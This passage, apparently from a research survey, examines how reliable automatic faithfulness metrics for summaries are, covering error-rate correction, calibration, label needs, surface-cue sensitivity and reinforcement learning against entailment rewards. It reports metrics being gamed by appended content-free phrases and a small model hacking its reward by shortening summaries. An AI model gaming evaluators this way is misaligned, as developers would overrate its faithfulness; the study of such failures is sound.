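The first term is correct rejections and the second is wrong ones. Solving for e gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

e = (r − (1 − TPR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For metric A, this is (0.341 − 0.32) / (0.68 + 0.53 − 1) = 0.021 / 0.21 = 10%. For metric B, it is (0.491 − 0.47) / 0.21, also 10%. With exact rates, both metrics give the true answer.

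In practice, the rates are estimates from a labelled sample, and the small denominator magnifies any mistake in them. If we estimated metric A's true positive rate at 70% instead of 68%, the corrected error rate would be 18%, while an estimate of 66% would make it 0.5%.

Godbole and Jia compared the corrections using Bespoke-7B on RAGTruth. They used one system's labelled claims to tune the threshold or estimate the two rates, then applied the result to the other five systems. They repeated this with each system as the labelled one. The table shows the average distance from the true error rate, in percentage points.

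| Claims | No correction | Threshold tuned to match error rate | Threshold tuned for balanced accuracy | Rate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| Descriptions of Yelp data | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 26.9 |

On average, matching the error rate helped on all four sets, but it did not help with every labelled system. On recent news, tuning on Mistral-7B, the system with the most errors, raised the average distance from 3.3 to 4.3 points.

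Rate correction did badly mainly because some of the labelled systems made almost no errors. On CNN/DailyMail, only 0.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims were unsupported, too few to estimate a true negative rate. When its labels were used for the correction, the other systems' estimates were off by 65.6 points on average, compared with only 1.8 to 2.4 points for any of the four systems with error rates of 4.8% or more. Godbole and Jia advise against basing the correction on the system with the lowest error rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had a similar problem when testing whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. With only three labelled items from outside the MovieLens catalogue, three of its four corrected rates were negative.

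A larger sample does not help if the metric's rates differ between systems. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo's overall rates imply that it should reject between 31.5% and 53.1% of any system's claims, whatever the system's true error rate. It rejected 8.7% of one system's claims and 62.1% of another's. After cutting off impossible values, the formula would estimate error rates of 0% and 100%, but the true error rates were 11.7% and 27.4%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes dividing the outputs into groups in which a judge behaves more consistently, but each group then needs labels.

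### When the labels come from the same claims

A developer who labels a random sample of the very claims being scored has a better option, called prediction-powered inference. It adds the average difference between human and metric verdicts in the sample to the metric's overall error rate. Suppose metric A reports 34.1% over 10,000 claims. In a labelled sample of 200, it rejects 35% and people reject 11%. The estimate is 34.1 + (11 − 35) = 10.1%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human figure and adds only a fraction λ of what the metric contributes:

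e = human rate in sample + λ (metric's overall rate − metric's rate in sample)

For a metric as weak as A, the best λ is about 0.08, and the estimate is 10.9%, almost the same as the human count.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the plain version is more precise than rate correction unless the metric is perfect. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. With 41 to 49 human labels, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with rate correction. But the standard formula gives a width of about 0.25 from 45 human labels alone, so these judges did not make the estimate more precise.

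Lee and colleagues show that rate correction, unlike prediction-powered inference, stays unbiased when the labelled sample has a different error rate from the new claims, provided the metric's two rates stay the same. It therefore suits cases where the labels are old and the metric's rates are stable, but the ExpertQA results are a reason to check that the rates are stable before using the method.

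### Calibrating scores group by group

The methods above correct an average, but Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026), in *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*, try to correct the scores of individual summaries. They call a metric calibrated if the summaries it scores at 0.85 have an average true score of 0.85, and likewise for every other score.

Group isotonic regression binning (GIRB) adjusts a metric's scores in two steps. It first clusters pairs of documents and summaries with similar embeddings, because a score of 0.7 may mean something different for news than for medicine. Within each cluster, it then fits a curve that maps raw scores to true scores and never falls. If raw scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have true scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, the last two true scores are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.8.

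In the main experiment, the "true" scores came from other automatic metrics, and a small model learned to predict them with little computation. Averaged across nine measures, GIRB was best or tied for best on 4.8 of six summary qualities, compared with 2.2 for an older binning method and 0.6 without calibration. For faithfulness, the average calibration error fell from 0.058 to 0.037. These results show closer agreement with another metric, but calibration doesn't correct that metric's own mistakes.

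Liu and colleagues also calibrated a version of G-Eval against human faithfulness ratings from *UniSumEval*. GIRB reduced the calibration error from 0.017 to 0.007 but raised the mean squared error from 0.052 to 0.060, although the paper's text describes an improvement on both. The scores became more accurate on average but less accurate for single summaries. This can happen because a metric can be well calibrated without telling good summaries from bad ones. For example, if 90% of summaries are faithful, a metric that gives every summary 0.9 is perfectly calibrated.

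GIRB also needs a lot of data. The main experiment used 30% of 76,945 pairs for calibration, or about 90 for each of 256 groups. Human labels for that many pairs would cost nearly $350,000 at *UniSumEval*'s rate of about $15 per summary.

### How many labels a user needs

The variance formulas of Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues give the number of labelled claims needed for a simpler aim, estimating one system's error rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence. The figures below assume that 10% of claims are unsupported, the labelled claims are a random sample, and the metric can score unlimited further claims.

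| Metric's TPR and TNR | Human labels alone | Rate correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% and 53% (metric A) | 138 | about 7,700 | 136 |
| 92% and 70% (GPT-4-turbo on council meetings) | 138 | about 350 | 99 |
| 95% and 90% (invented) | 138 | 110 | 61 |

For metric A, someone with 138 labels would do better to count them than to use rate correction. Rate correction would need over fifty times as many labels because it uses them only to estimate the metric's two rates. If those rates were equal, both would have to be about 93% before rate correction beat a plain count at this error rate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena and found none good enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

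Scoring more claims automatically cannot make up for too few labels, because the metric's rates remain uncertain (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026). *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled examples for each of two groups of responses. Correction changed the difference between the groups from 0.113 to 0.032, while the main rater's labels gave 0.070, and the study concludes that 48 per group are too few for a precise figure. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) combined human judgements with the metrics of the time and cut the cost of evaluation by only 7% to 13%.

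Comparing two systems takes more labels than measuring one. A developer needs about 200 human labels per system for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%, and about 3,800 per system if the rates are 10% and 12%. Claims from the same summary tend to resemble each other, which raises these numbers. A developer who wants to estimate the share of unfaithful summaries has to count summaries instead of claims, and needs about 370 of them for a margin of error of 5 points if the true share is 40%.

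## Surface cues that raise scores without improving faithfulness

Tuning and correction change how people use a metric's scores, but not what affects them. Training a checker on labelled pairs reinforces any pattern that predicts the label. Supported claims tend to share more words with their source than unsupported claims do, so word overlap helps predict the label even though it isn't what makes a claim supported.

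Suppose a training set has 500 supported claims, 400 of which reuse most of the source's wording, and 500 unsupported claims, 150 of which do. A model that accepts every claim with high overlap and rejects the rest is right 75% of the time, since (400 + 350) / 1,000 = 0.75. That is higher than AlignScore's 70.4% on LLM-AggreFact, but the model would accept the false reversal of the library story and reject the true paraphrase. Accuracy alone won't reveal this problem if the test claims have the same mix as the training claims. To detect it, researchers have to vary either the cue or the faithfulness while keeping the other fixed.

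### Early tests with planted errors

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, set out five conditions for a valid faithfulness metric:

- Boundedness: a summary scores no lower than an unrelated summary and no higher than a faithful reference.
- Sensitivity: the score falls as the number of errors rises.
- Robustness: it does so for every type of error.
- Generality: the other conditions hold for different kinds of text.
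- Human correlation: the scores agree with human judgements.

To test the first four, they planted one, two or three errors in reference summaries and scored the results against the source. ROUGE-1 failed on XSum, rising from 10.6 for the intact references to 10.9 for those with three errors that didn't involve names or other entities. BERTScore fell only from 83.8 to 83.3, while a random summary of another article still scored 80.1. The question-answering metric FEQA dropped from 27.9 to 15.8 after three entity errors, but only to 26.1 after three errors of other kinds.

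A metric that did well on planted errors could still fail on real summaries. FEQA's correlation with the number of planted errors was −1.00, the ideal value, but on 250 XSum summaries written by a model, its correlation with the errors people found was 0.04. The −1.00 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only three average scores.

Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, began by reading 140 claims that FactCC had misjudged. The most common type, at 31%, was a faithful claim that left out a detail, such as a first name or a place. They then wrote rules for four kinds of edit: replacing a word with its opposite, changing a number, changing a name, and cutting a clause or phrase. They applied each kind of edit to six sets of claims, which gave them 24 test sets.

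The invented reversal of the library story is an edit of the first kind. The table shows how often six checkers rejected sentences from the article and from reference summaries, before and after such an edit. The percentages are calculated from the accuracies in the study.

| Checker | Article sentences | With an opposite word | Reference sentences | With an opposite word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 27% | 35% | 59% | 63% |
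| FEQA | 19% | 28% | 63% | 73% |
| DAE | 33% | 35% | 22% | 25% |
| NLI classifier (BERT) | 24% | 28% | 23% | 40% |
| NLI classifier (RoBERTa) | 7% | 12% | 48% | 52% |
| NLI classifier (ELECTRA) | 20% | 26% | 26% | 33% |

A good checker would reject almost nothing in the first and third columns of figures and almost everything in the other two. FactCC's verdicts depended far more on whether a sentence came from the article or from a reference than on whether it was true. The comparison is rough, because some of the references may have been unfaithful and some sentences have no word to reverse, but a good checker would still be recognizable despite both problems.

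FactCC was much better at detecting changed names, which its training data included, so Chen, Liu and Qiu tried adding edited examples to that data. They trained one version of FactCC on half its original data and another on the same half plus 34,912 edited examples. The added examples raised the share of reversed article sentences that FactCC rejected from 27% to 86%. On the six unedited sets, however, accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +4.4 points. The same rules had produced the training edits and the test edits, so most of the improvement was in detecting the kinds of errors that the added examples contained.

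### Cases that surface features can settle

The checkers in those tests date from 2020 or earlier. In a NeurIPS 2025 study, Ramprasad and Wallace examined newer ones: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore, the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini prompted as a judge.

They first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone. These included the overlap in word pairs, the share of the summary's names that occur in the source, the share of new words, the similarity of sentence embeddings, and the length of the source relative to the summary. The network never saw the texts themselves. Its predictions on new cases sorted them into three groups:

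| Group | The network's prediction |
|---|---|
| Easy | Correct and confident |
| Medium | Right or wrong, but with low confidence |
| Hard | Wrong, though confident |

A hard case might be a false sentence that closely matches the source's wording, such as one that reverses its meaning, or a faithful paraphrase.

All six metrics had their highest ROC AUC on the easy cases. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply on the medium cases. The other four dropped less there, but they also had trouble with the hard cases.

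This result fits the idea that the metrics rely on surface cues, but it doesn't prove it, partly because wrong human labels collect in the hard group. Suppose 5% of 1,000 labels are wrong and the network's prediction matches the truth 80% of the time, whether or not the label does. Ignoring confidence, the network would disagree with 230 labels, 40 of them wrong. A perfect metric would then score 83% on the cases the network got "wrong" and 99% on the rest, so some drop is to be expected from any metric.

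### Corrections compared with harmless edits

A more direct test compares two kinds of change to the same summary. Ramprasad and Wallace used unfaithful summaries from the GenAudit dataset, in which people had corrected each error with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the summaries in ways meant to preserve their faithfulness, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, reordering sentences or replacing words with synonyms. A good metric's score should rise after a correction and barely move after a harmless edit.

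Only GPT-4o-mini's scores consistently changed after real corrections and stayed stable after harmless edits. SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were too sensitive to harmless edits, and some metrics' scores changed more after such edits than after real corrections. QuestEval's scores, by contrast, barely changed after corrections.

Negation caused particular trouble for MiniCheck and UniEval. For example, a summary stating that the author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day was rewritten to say that the author "did not realize" that the test "was not on the day they thought". The meaning is nearly the same, but rewrites like this often lowered the score. If "not" appeared mostly in false claims in a checker's training data, the checker could easily learn to associate the word with errors.

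Another edit added an irrelevant sentence from the source to a summary that still contained its original error. This raised the score disproportionately for every metric except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini, often by at least as much as correcting the error did. In the library example, the edit would add the faithful sentence "The last day of lending will be 14 March" after "The council voted to keep the library", leaving the error in place.

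Mujahid and colleagues, who tested no prompted judges, made the same kinds of harmless edit to summaries of long documents and again found sensitivity to negation. UniEval's scores fell on negated summaries of legal, fictional and scientific texts. Bespoke-7B's scores changed very little under the other edits, but negation affected them too, especially for legal judgments. AlignScore's scores fell sharply when legal summaries were paraphrased, negated or shortened. They seemed steadier on fiction and science, but there they averaged between 0.10 and 0.27 before any edit, so they had little room to fall. The study has no human labels, so it can't rule out that GPT-4o, which wrote the edits, introduced some real errors.

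### Phrases with no content

If metrics respond to surface cues, it should be possible to raise their scores on purpose. Ramprasad and Wallace took the 20% of summaries that each metric scored highest and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them. "The document" and "document discusses" were among the top hundred, so they used "the document discusses", which isn't a complete sentence, as their first test phrase. Such wording probably goes with high scores because it introduces vague statements, which are rarely wrong. The second test phrase was a claim that the summary was faithful, worded slightly differently for each metric.

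Adding either phrase to the end of a summary raised the scores of SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as a human correction did. The phrases alone scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding a phrase often raised scores more than replacing a small summariser, such as Llama-7B or BART, with a large one, such as GPT-4 or Gemini.

GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed. This and the results on edits make it the most robust of the six, although its scores may reflect its training data rather than the source when the two conflict.

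Four illustrative examples from the study help explain the increase. The last column is the plain average of the first two scores.

| Metric | Summary | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase | Average of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

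Averaging the sentence scores explains the whole increase for UniEval and MiniCheck, but only part of it for AlignScore and SummaC-Conv. If a summary has n sentences with an average score of S, adding a sentence that scores p raises the average by (p − S) / (n + 1). With two sentences, S = 0.60 and p = 0.98, the gain is 0.13, which is within the range Ramprasad and Wallace observed. The formula implies that the lowest-scoring summaries gain the most.

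Giving an empty phrase a score near 1 is partly defensible, because a phrase that makes no claim can't contradict the source. But averaging that score with the others can raise the summary's score without making its claims any more faithful. Using the lowest sentence score avoids this, because adding a sentence can't raise it. GPT-4o-mini may have been less affected because it rated each summary as a whole instead of averaging sentence scores.

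Human labels may contribute to the averaging. *Averaging Bias* compared yes-or-no human labels for whole summaries with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five LLM judges. Under the strict rule, the human label should follow the lowest sentence verdict. But the human label correlated better with the average verdict for all five judges on two of the four datasets, and for three of the five judges on the other two. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the correlation on the HaluEval dataset was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the minimum.

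The minimum is more sensitive to a judge wrongly rejecting a sentence, so the study also checked by hand for real errors. In summaries that people had labelled faithful, an annotator examined sentences that all five judges had flagged and confirmed 61 of 78 as unfaithful. Readers seem to forgive one false sentence among several true ones. A metric trained on their labels may learn to do the same, and it will score better for doing so on a test based on those labels.

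Metrics that compare a summary with a reference can have a similar weakness. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) added unrelated sentences to summaries. Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE and BLEU fell every time, but the metrics that researchers usually recommend as more sensitive to content detected the additions least reliably.

### Whether edited summaries are a fair test

Real summarisers don't normally end a summary with "the document discusses". Ramprasad and Wallace consider the objection that such inputs are unlike anything the metrics were built for, and that strange scores are therefore no surprise. They reply that researchers present these metrics as suitable for any document and summary pair, so it is unclear which inputs would count as outside their range.

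The reply is a good answer to the claim that a metric works on arbitrary text, but it doesn't show that ordinary scores are wrong. A developer can't use the added-phrase test to find out how many normal summaries have inflated scores. The objection is also weaker for paraphrases, shorter versions and human corrections, because they resemble text that a summariser might produce. Once someone selects or trains a summariser by its score, odd phrases stop being unlikely, because anything that raises the score becomes more common.

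The best evidence comes from unedited claims. Godbole and Jia reused the claims and five metrics from their comparison of error rates, and measured the share of each claim's word pairs that occur in its source. They divided the claims into five groups by this share and calculated each metric's true positive and true negative rates in each group.

In summarisation, the metrics caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely matched the source's wording. They also rejected too many supported claims that shared few word pairs with the source. The library summaries are extreme examples of both problems. Eight of the ten word pairs in the reversal appear in the story, but none of the thirteen in the paraphrase do.

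This matters when a developer compares a summariser that copies its source with one that rewords it. As an invented example, suppose 10% of each system's claims are unsupported. For the copying system, a metric accepts 95% of supported claims and rejects 50% of unsupported ones. For the rewording system, the rates are 75% and 85%. The metric would give error rates of 9.5% and 31%, though the two systems are equally faithful. Godbole and Jia found a bias in the same direction.

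Part of the pattern could arise because an unsupported claim that closely matches the source often differs from it by only a word or two, and such errors are hard for anyone to spot, including the people who supplied the labels. The experiments with opposite words control for this by planting an equally small error in copied and reworded sentences. FactCC and FEQA still rejected the reworded sentences much more often, whether they were true or false. But these are old checkers, and no comparable test separates the effect of error size from a preference for copied wording in GPT-4-turbo or Bespoke-7B. Godbole and Jia's result does show that a prompted judge isn't automatically free of the problem. GPT-4o-mini's stability when someone adds an empty phrase is weak evidence of how well it detects one wrong word in a copied sentence.

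### Training checkers to ignore wording

Two checkers from 2026 try to remove the dependence on wording during training. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, start from the principle that a paraphrase should get the same verdict as the original. They translate each document and claim into French and back to obtain new wording. Training then minimises the usual classification error while penalising two things: a difference between the verdicts on the two versions, and a wrong verdict on the paraphrase. The difference is measured by

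J(p, q) = ½ [KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)]

where p and q are the predicted probabilities for the two versions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The weight of each penalty grows during training for as long as the model violates it. The resulting checker, CCHD, averaged an F1 of 79.7 on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 74.2 for AlignScore and 78.5 for the best version of FactCG. With only the penalty for different verdicts, it scored 78.4.

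*Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker, CPIL, that first learns to give paraphrases of the same case similar internal representations, and to separate a supported claim from an unsupported one about the same document. Because both claims are about the same document, the model can't tell them apart by topic. CPIL reached an average F1 of 81.6 with about 500 labelled examples. In a version trained on about 330 examples, replacing the same-document contrasts with random ones lowered the average F1 from 81.0 to 76.2.

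These averages are weak evidence that the checkers ignore surface cues. CPIL's thresholds are chosen to maximise F1 for supported claims, which is high for checkers that accept most claims when most claims are supported. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries, where 90% of claims are supported, accepting everything would give an F1 of 2 × 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 + 1), or 94.7%, and CPIL scored 94.8%. If its reported F1 is also for supported claims, as the choice of threshold suggests, that score doesn't show that it catches any errors there.

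Paraphrasing by machine translation carries its own risk, because if a translation changes a number or drops a "not", the checker learns that the change doesn't matter. Chen, Lin and colleagues acknowledge this risk but used every translation without checking it by hand. Both studies evaluate their checkers only by F1 on LLM-AggreFact, so it remains unknown whether either checker would reject a reversed sentence or ignore an empty phrase.

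## Training a summariser to raise an entailment score

A developer can use a faithfulness metric to improve a summariser as well as to test one. Filtering uses the metric before training to remove examples whose reference summaries the source does not support. Reranking uses it after training to choose the highest-scoring of several summaries the model has written of a document. Reinforcement learning uses it during training to score the model's own summaries, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

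Filtering changes the examples the model imitates but gives it no feedback on its own mistakes. Reranking can only choose among summaries the model generates, and it takes extra computation for every document. Reinforcement learning takes more computation during training, but afterwards the model needs to generate only one summary per document. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* is closer to reranking, because it uses a factuality score to choose which sentences go into a summary of limited length.

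### How a metric becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning for a summariser usually works like this:

1. A developer trains a model in the ordinary way, to imitate reference summaries.
2. The model writes a summary of a document, picking each token at random according to its probability.
3. The metric scores the finished summary. This score is the reward.
4. The training program compares the reward with the one it expected. If the reward is higher, the program makes the summary's tokens more probable, and if it is lower, less probable.
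5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 thousands of times with other documents.

Early rewards of this kind needed a reference summary. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) trained a model to summarise radiology reports. A program checked the model's summary and the radiologist's for a fixed list of findings, such as pneumonia. The reward combined ROUGE-L with the share of findings on which the two summaries agreed. Two radiologists compared summaries of 50 reports. They judged the new model's summary more correct and complete than the original model's in 31% of comparisons and less so in 14%, but more fluent in 7% and less fluent in 33%.

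That reward penalises a missing finding as much as an invented one. The original model often wrote "no significant interval change" whatever the report contained, and training reduced the share of summaries that said this from 34% to 24%. But the method only works where a short list covers most of the important facts, and it assumes the reference is right.

An entailment score needs only the source and the summary, so a developer can train on documents that nobody has summarised and doesn't have to pay people to compare summaries. The score also doesn't reward the model for imitating unsupported details in reference summaries. Such details are common in XSum. But the score doesn't measure completeness, so a vague summary can score as high as an informative one.

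### The reward formula

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) tested such a reward on XSum in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They started from T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters, already trained on the reference summaries, and used a version of the TRUE classifier as the checker.

The reward for a summary y of a source x is

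R = (1 − α) log P(entailment | x, y) + α Σₜ log [p₀(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x) / p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x)]

where p₀ is the model before reinforcement learning and p is the model in training. The first term is the logarithm of the checker's probability that the source entails the summary. The second is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the new model favours wording that the original model would rarely have used. It is there to stop the model from forgetting how to summarise while it raises the entailment score. The weight α sets the balance between the two.

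Suppose the original summariser adds an opening date to its summary of the library story, and the new one has learned to leave it out. With invented figures, the rewards might be:

| Summary | Entailment probability | p / p₀ for the whole summary | Reward, α = 0.1 | Reward, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the library, which opened in 1931. | 0.50 | 1 | −0.62 | −0.55 |
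| The council voted to close the library. | 0.95 | 20 | −0.35 | −0.64 |

The faithful summary gets a higher reward than the unfaithful one under the lighter penalty but a lower reward under the heavier one, because the heavier penalty for the new model's distance from the original exceeds the gain in entailment.

Roit and colleagues trained one version with α = 0.1 and another with α = 0.2. The second also used a lower sampling temperature, which keeps the model closer to its most probable wording. Each run of the largest model took 20,000 steps, or about 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips. They did 24 of these runs to find good settings.

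### What the checker and people found

For comparison, Roit and colleagues used the same checker to filter the training data, which left 60% of the examples. They also trained a model on all the examples, each labelled by whether the checker had accepted its summary, and then always asked the model for the accepted kind. The checker accepted 71.6% of this model's summaries.

Eleven trained raters assessed summaries of 100 test articles, with three raters for each summary. They answered yes or no to whether the article supported everything in the summary, whether the summary captured the main idea, and whether it was free of unimportant details. The instructions told them to answer no for even a slight departure. These are the results for the 11-billion-parameter models, with lengths in tokens:

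| Summaries | Checker's pass rate | Faithful | Main idea | Concise | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Model trained on filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, heavier penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, lighter penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |
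| Human-written references | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | – |

The share of faithful answers more than doubled with the lighter penalty, so the higher pass rate reflects a real improvement. The published margins of error are about 5 points, but they were calculated as if the three ratings of each summary were independent. Counting each summary once would give margins of about 10 points, still much smaller than the 29-point gain. Using the same checker as a filter instead of a reward gained only 4 points, which could be chance.

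Raters scored the trained model's summaries higher for conciseness and main ideas as well as for faithfulness. The gain in conciseness is easy to explain, because invented background details are also unimportant. The gain in main ideas is more surprising. Perhaps the original model's errors sometimes obscured the main point, or raters who noticed an error marked the whole summary down.

The method also raised the pass rate on a set of Reddit posts from 94.1% to 99.4%. An earlier model trained on human preferences between summaries reached 94.6%, but its summaries had more room for error because they averaged 37 tokens, against 27 for the model trained on entailment. No human raters assessed the Reddit summaries for this comparison.

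### Shorter summaries and missing details

With the lighter penalty, XSum summaries became 18% shorter and reused somewhat more of the article's wording. Roit and colleagues say the summaries got shorter because the model mentioned fewer details, which leaves fewer places for an error.

They also looked at how individual summaries changed during training with the heavier penalty. From 200 documents, they collected 60 cases in which the checker's verdict had changed between one saved version of the model and the next, nearly always from unsupported to supported. Some summaries changed in more than one way:

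| Change | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A detail disappears | 27 | "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" becomes "arrested" |
| The main statement changes | 16 | An official first says that Boko Haram is no longer a threat, then denies that it attacked a mosque |
| A broader phrase replaces a specific one | 13 | "landed in Florida" becomes "returned to Earth" |
| One participant or detail replaces another | 8 | One footballer's name replaces another's |

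Deleting a detail corrects a summary if the detail was invented, but makes it less useful if the source supports it. The count of 27 doesn't separate these cases, and neither do the raters' answers, because the raters were asked about the main idea but not about other useful details that might be missing.

The smallest model's pass rate rose during training, but its summaries shrank to about half the length of the references, which Roit and colleagues call hacking the reward. Under the same settings, the larger models' summaries changed only slightly in length. Roit and colleagues suggest that a large original model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, which makes the KL penalty more effective against them. Size may not be the only factor, since a small model trained with other settings kept its summaries at an average of 17.7 tokens while its pass rate rose from 52.4% to 79.9%.

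### Errors the checker could not detect

After training, the checker accepted 94.7% of summaries, but only 56.6% of the raters' answers agreed. The gap was 37 points before training and 38 afterwards, so training did not create it. Part of it comes from the raters' strict instructions.

Training the summariser reduced the share of errors that the checker could find. Before training, people judged 72.7% of summaries unfaithful and the checker rejected 36.1%, so it missed at least half of the unfaithful ones. After training, people judged 43.4% unfaithful and the checker rejected 5.3%, so it missed at least 87%. The checker was the same, but training had removed most of the errors it could detect.

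The numbers fit this explanation well. If every summary the checker rejected was unfaithful, then 36.6% of the original summaries contained only errors it missed. Adding the 5.3% it still rejected after training gives 41.9%, close to the 43.4% that people judged unfaithful. The match is approximate because the pass rates cover the whole test set, while the human ratings cover only 100 articles.

Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries from the lighter-penalty model that most raters had called unfaithful. In 28 of them, the error was a small addition such as a name, number, place or job title. Only five contradicted their article. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article did not mention his job. He had been an ambassador, and the checker, which is a large language model, may have accepted such additions because of facts it learned in training.

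Reinforcement learning cannot correct these errors. If the checker gives a summary the same score with or without the job title, removing the title does not increase the reward. The KL penalty may even favour keeping it, because the original model learned from references full of such background. A developer who measured progress only by the pass rate would conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

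### Raising one metric and measuring the others

A different metric might detect what the training metric misses. Roit and colleagues also scored the summaries with Q², a question-answering metric not used in training, and the score rose from 41.1 to 54.8. This rise agrees with the human ratings, but improvements on one metric don't always carry over to another.

Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022), in *X-FACTOR*, tested this without reinforcement learning. They used faithfulness metrics to filter XSum's training data, to rerank summaries from Pegasus, and to train a second model that rewrites poor summaries. For reranking, they sampled several summaries of each article, kept the one a chosen metric scored highest, and then scored the selected summaries with all seven metrics. The table shows four of these, including FactGraph, a checker that also uses a graph of each sentence's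 meaning. ANLI is an entailment classifier.

| Summaries chosen by | ANLI score | SummaC score | FactCC score | FactGraph score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 75.9 | 22.9 | 32.6 | 19.3 |
| ANLI | **86.8** | 23.4 | 32.0 | 20.1 |
| SummaC | 77.6 | **24.1** | 33.4 | 21.1 |
| FactCC | 76.0 | 23.0 | **45.1** | 20.0 |
| FactGraph | 75.5 | 23.4 | 36.9 | **25.2** |

The table only weakly supports Chaudhury and colleagues' conclusion that tuning towards one faithfulness metric can improve the others. Choosing summaries by FactCC raised the FactCC score by 12.5 points but none of the other three by more than 0.7. Choosing by ANLI slightly lowered the FactCC score. One reason is that the top-scoring summary in a group is often one that the metric overrates, and another metric may not overrate it.

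The correlations between metrics on the selected summaries show the same thing. They were between 0.34 and 0.39 for SummaC and FactGraph, but below 0.04 for ANLI and FactCC. Improvements carried over better from one metric to another on CNN/DailyMail, where selecting summaries by FactCC raised the SummaC score from 38.2 to 42.4 and the FactGraph score from 78.0 to 80.5.

Filtering had larger effects in both directions. Training only on examples that SummaC scored highly raised the FactGraph score on XSum from 19.3 to 30.6, but lowered the ANLI score from 75.9 to 69.7 and ROUGE-L from 38.0 to 31.2. Filtering by ANLI lowered even the ANLI score, to 69.3, possibly because it left fewer than 7,000 training examples.

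Chaudhury and colleagues did not ask people to rate the new summaries, so we can't tell from the study which metric was right when the metrics disagreed. In one of the study's examples, the summary lost detail, as happened with reinforcement learning. For an article about UN warnings of genocide and ethnic cleansing in South Sudan, the model trained on ANLI-filtered data wrote only that the country's civil war "is spiralling out of control", which is faithful but omits the warnings.

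### Learning from pairs of summaries

Some recent studies replace the numerical reward with pairs of summaries, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the preferred summary, w, more probable relative to the rejected one, l. It minimises

L = −log σ(β {log [p(w | x) / p₀(w | x)] − log [p(l | x) / p₀(l | x)]})

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the original model, p₀, holds the new one back. At first the two models are identical and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the new model doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the loss with β = 0.5 falls to 0.41.

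*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* builds its pairs from a model's own summaries. Two similar summaries of a document form a pair only if SBERTScore and SummaC-Conv prefer the same one, which excludes between 27% and 37% of pairs. The researchers had first tried using metric scores directly as rewards, but unless both the summariser and the metric were large, the model often forgot how to summarise. They report no such failures with DPO. On XSum, they judged faithfulness with AlignScore and asked ChatGPT which of two summaries was better overall:

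| Model | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | ChatGPT preferred the new summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.2 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0% |

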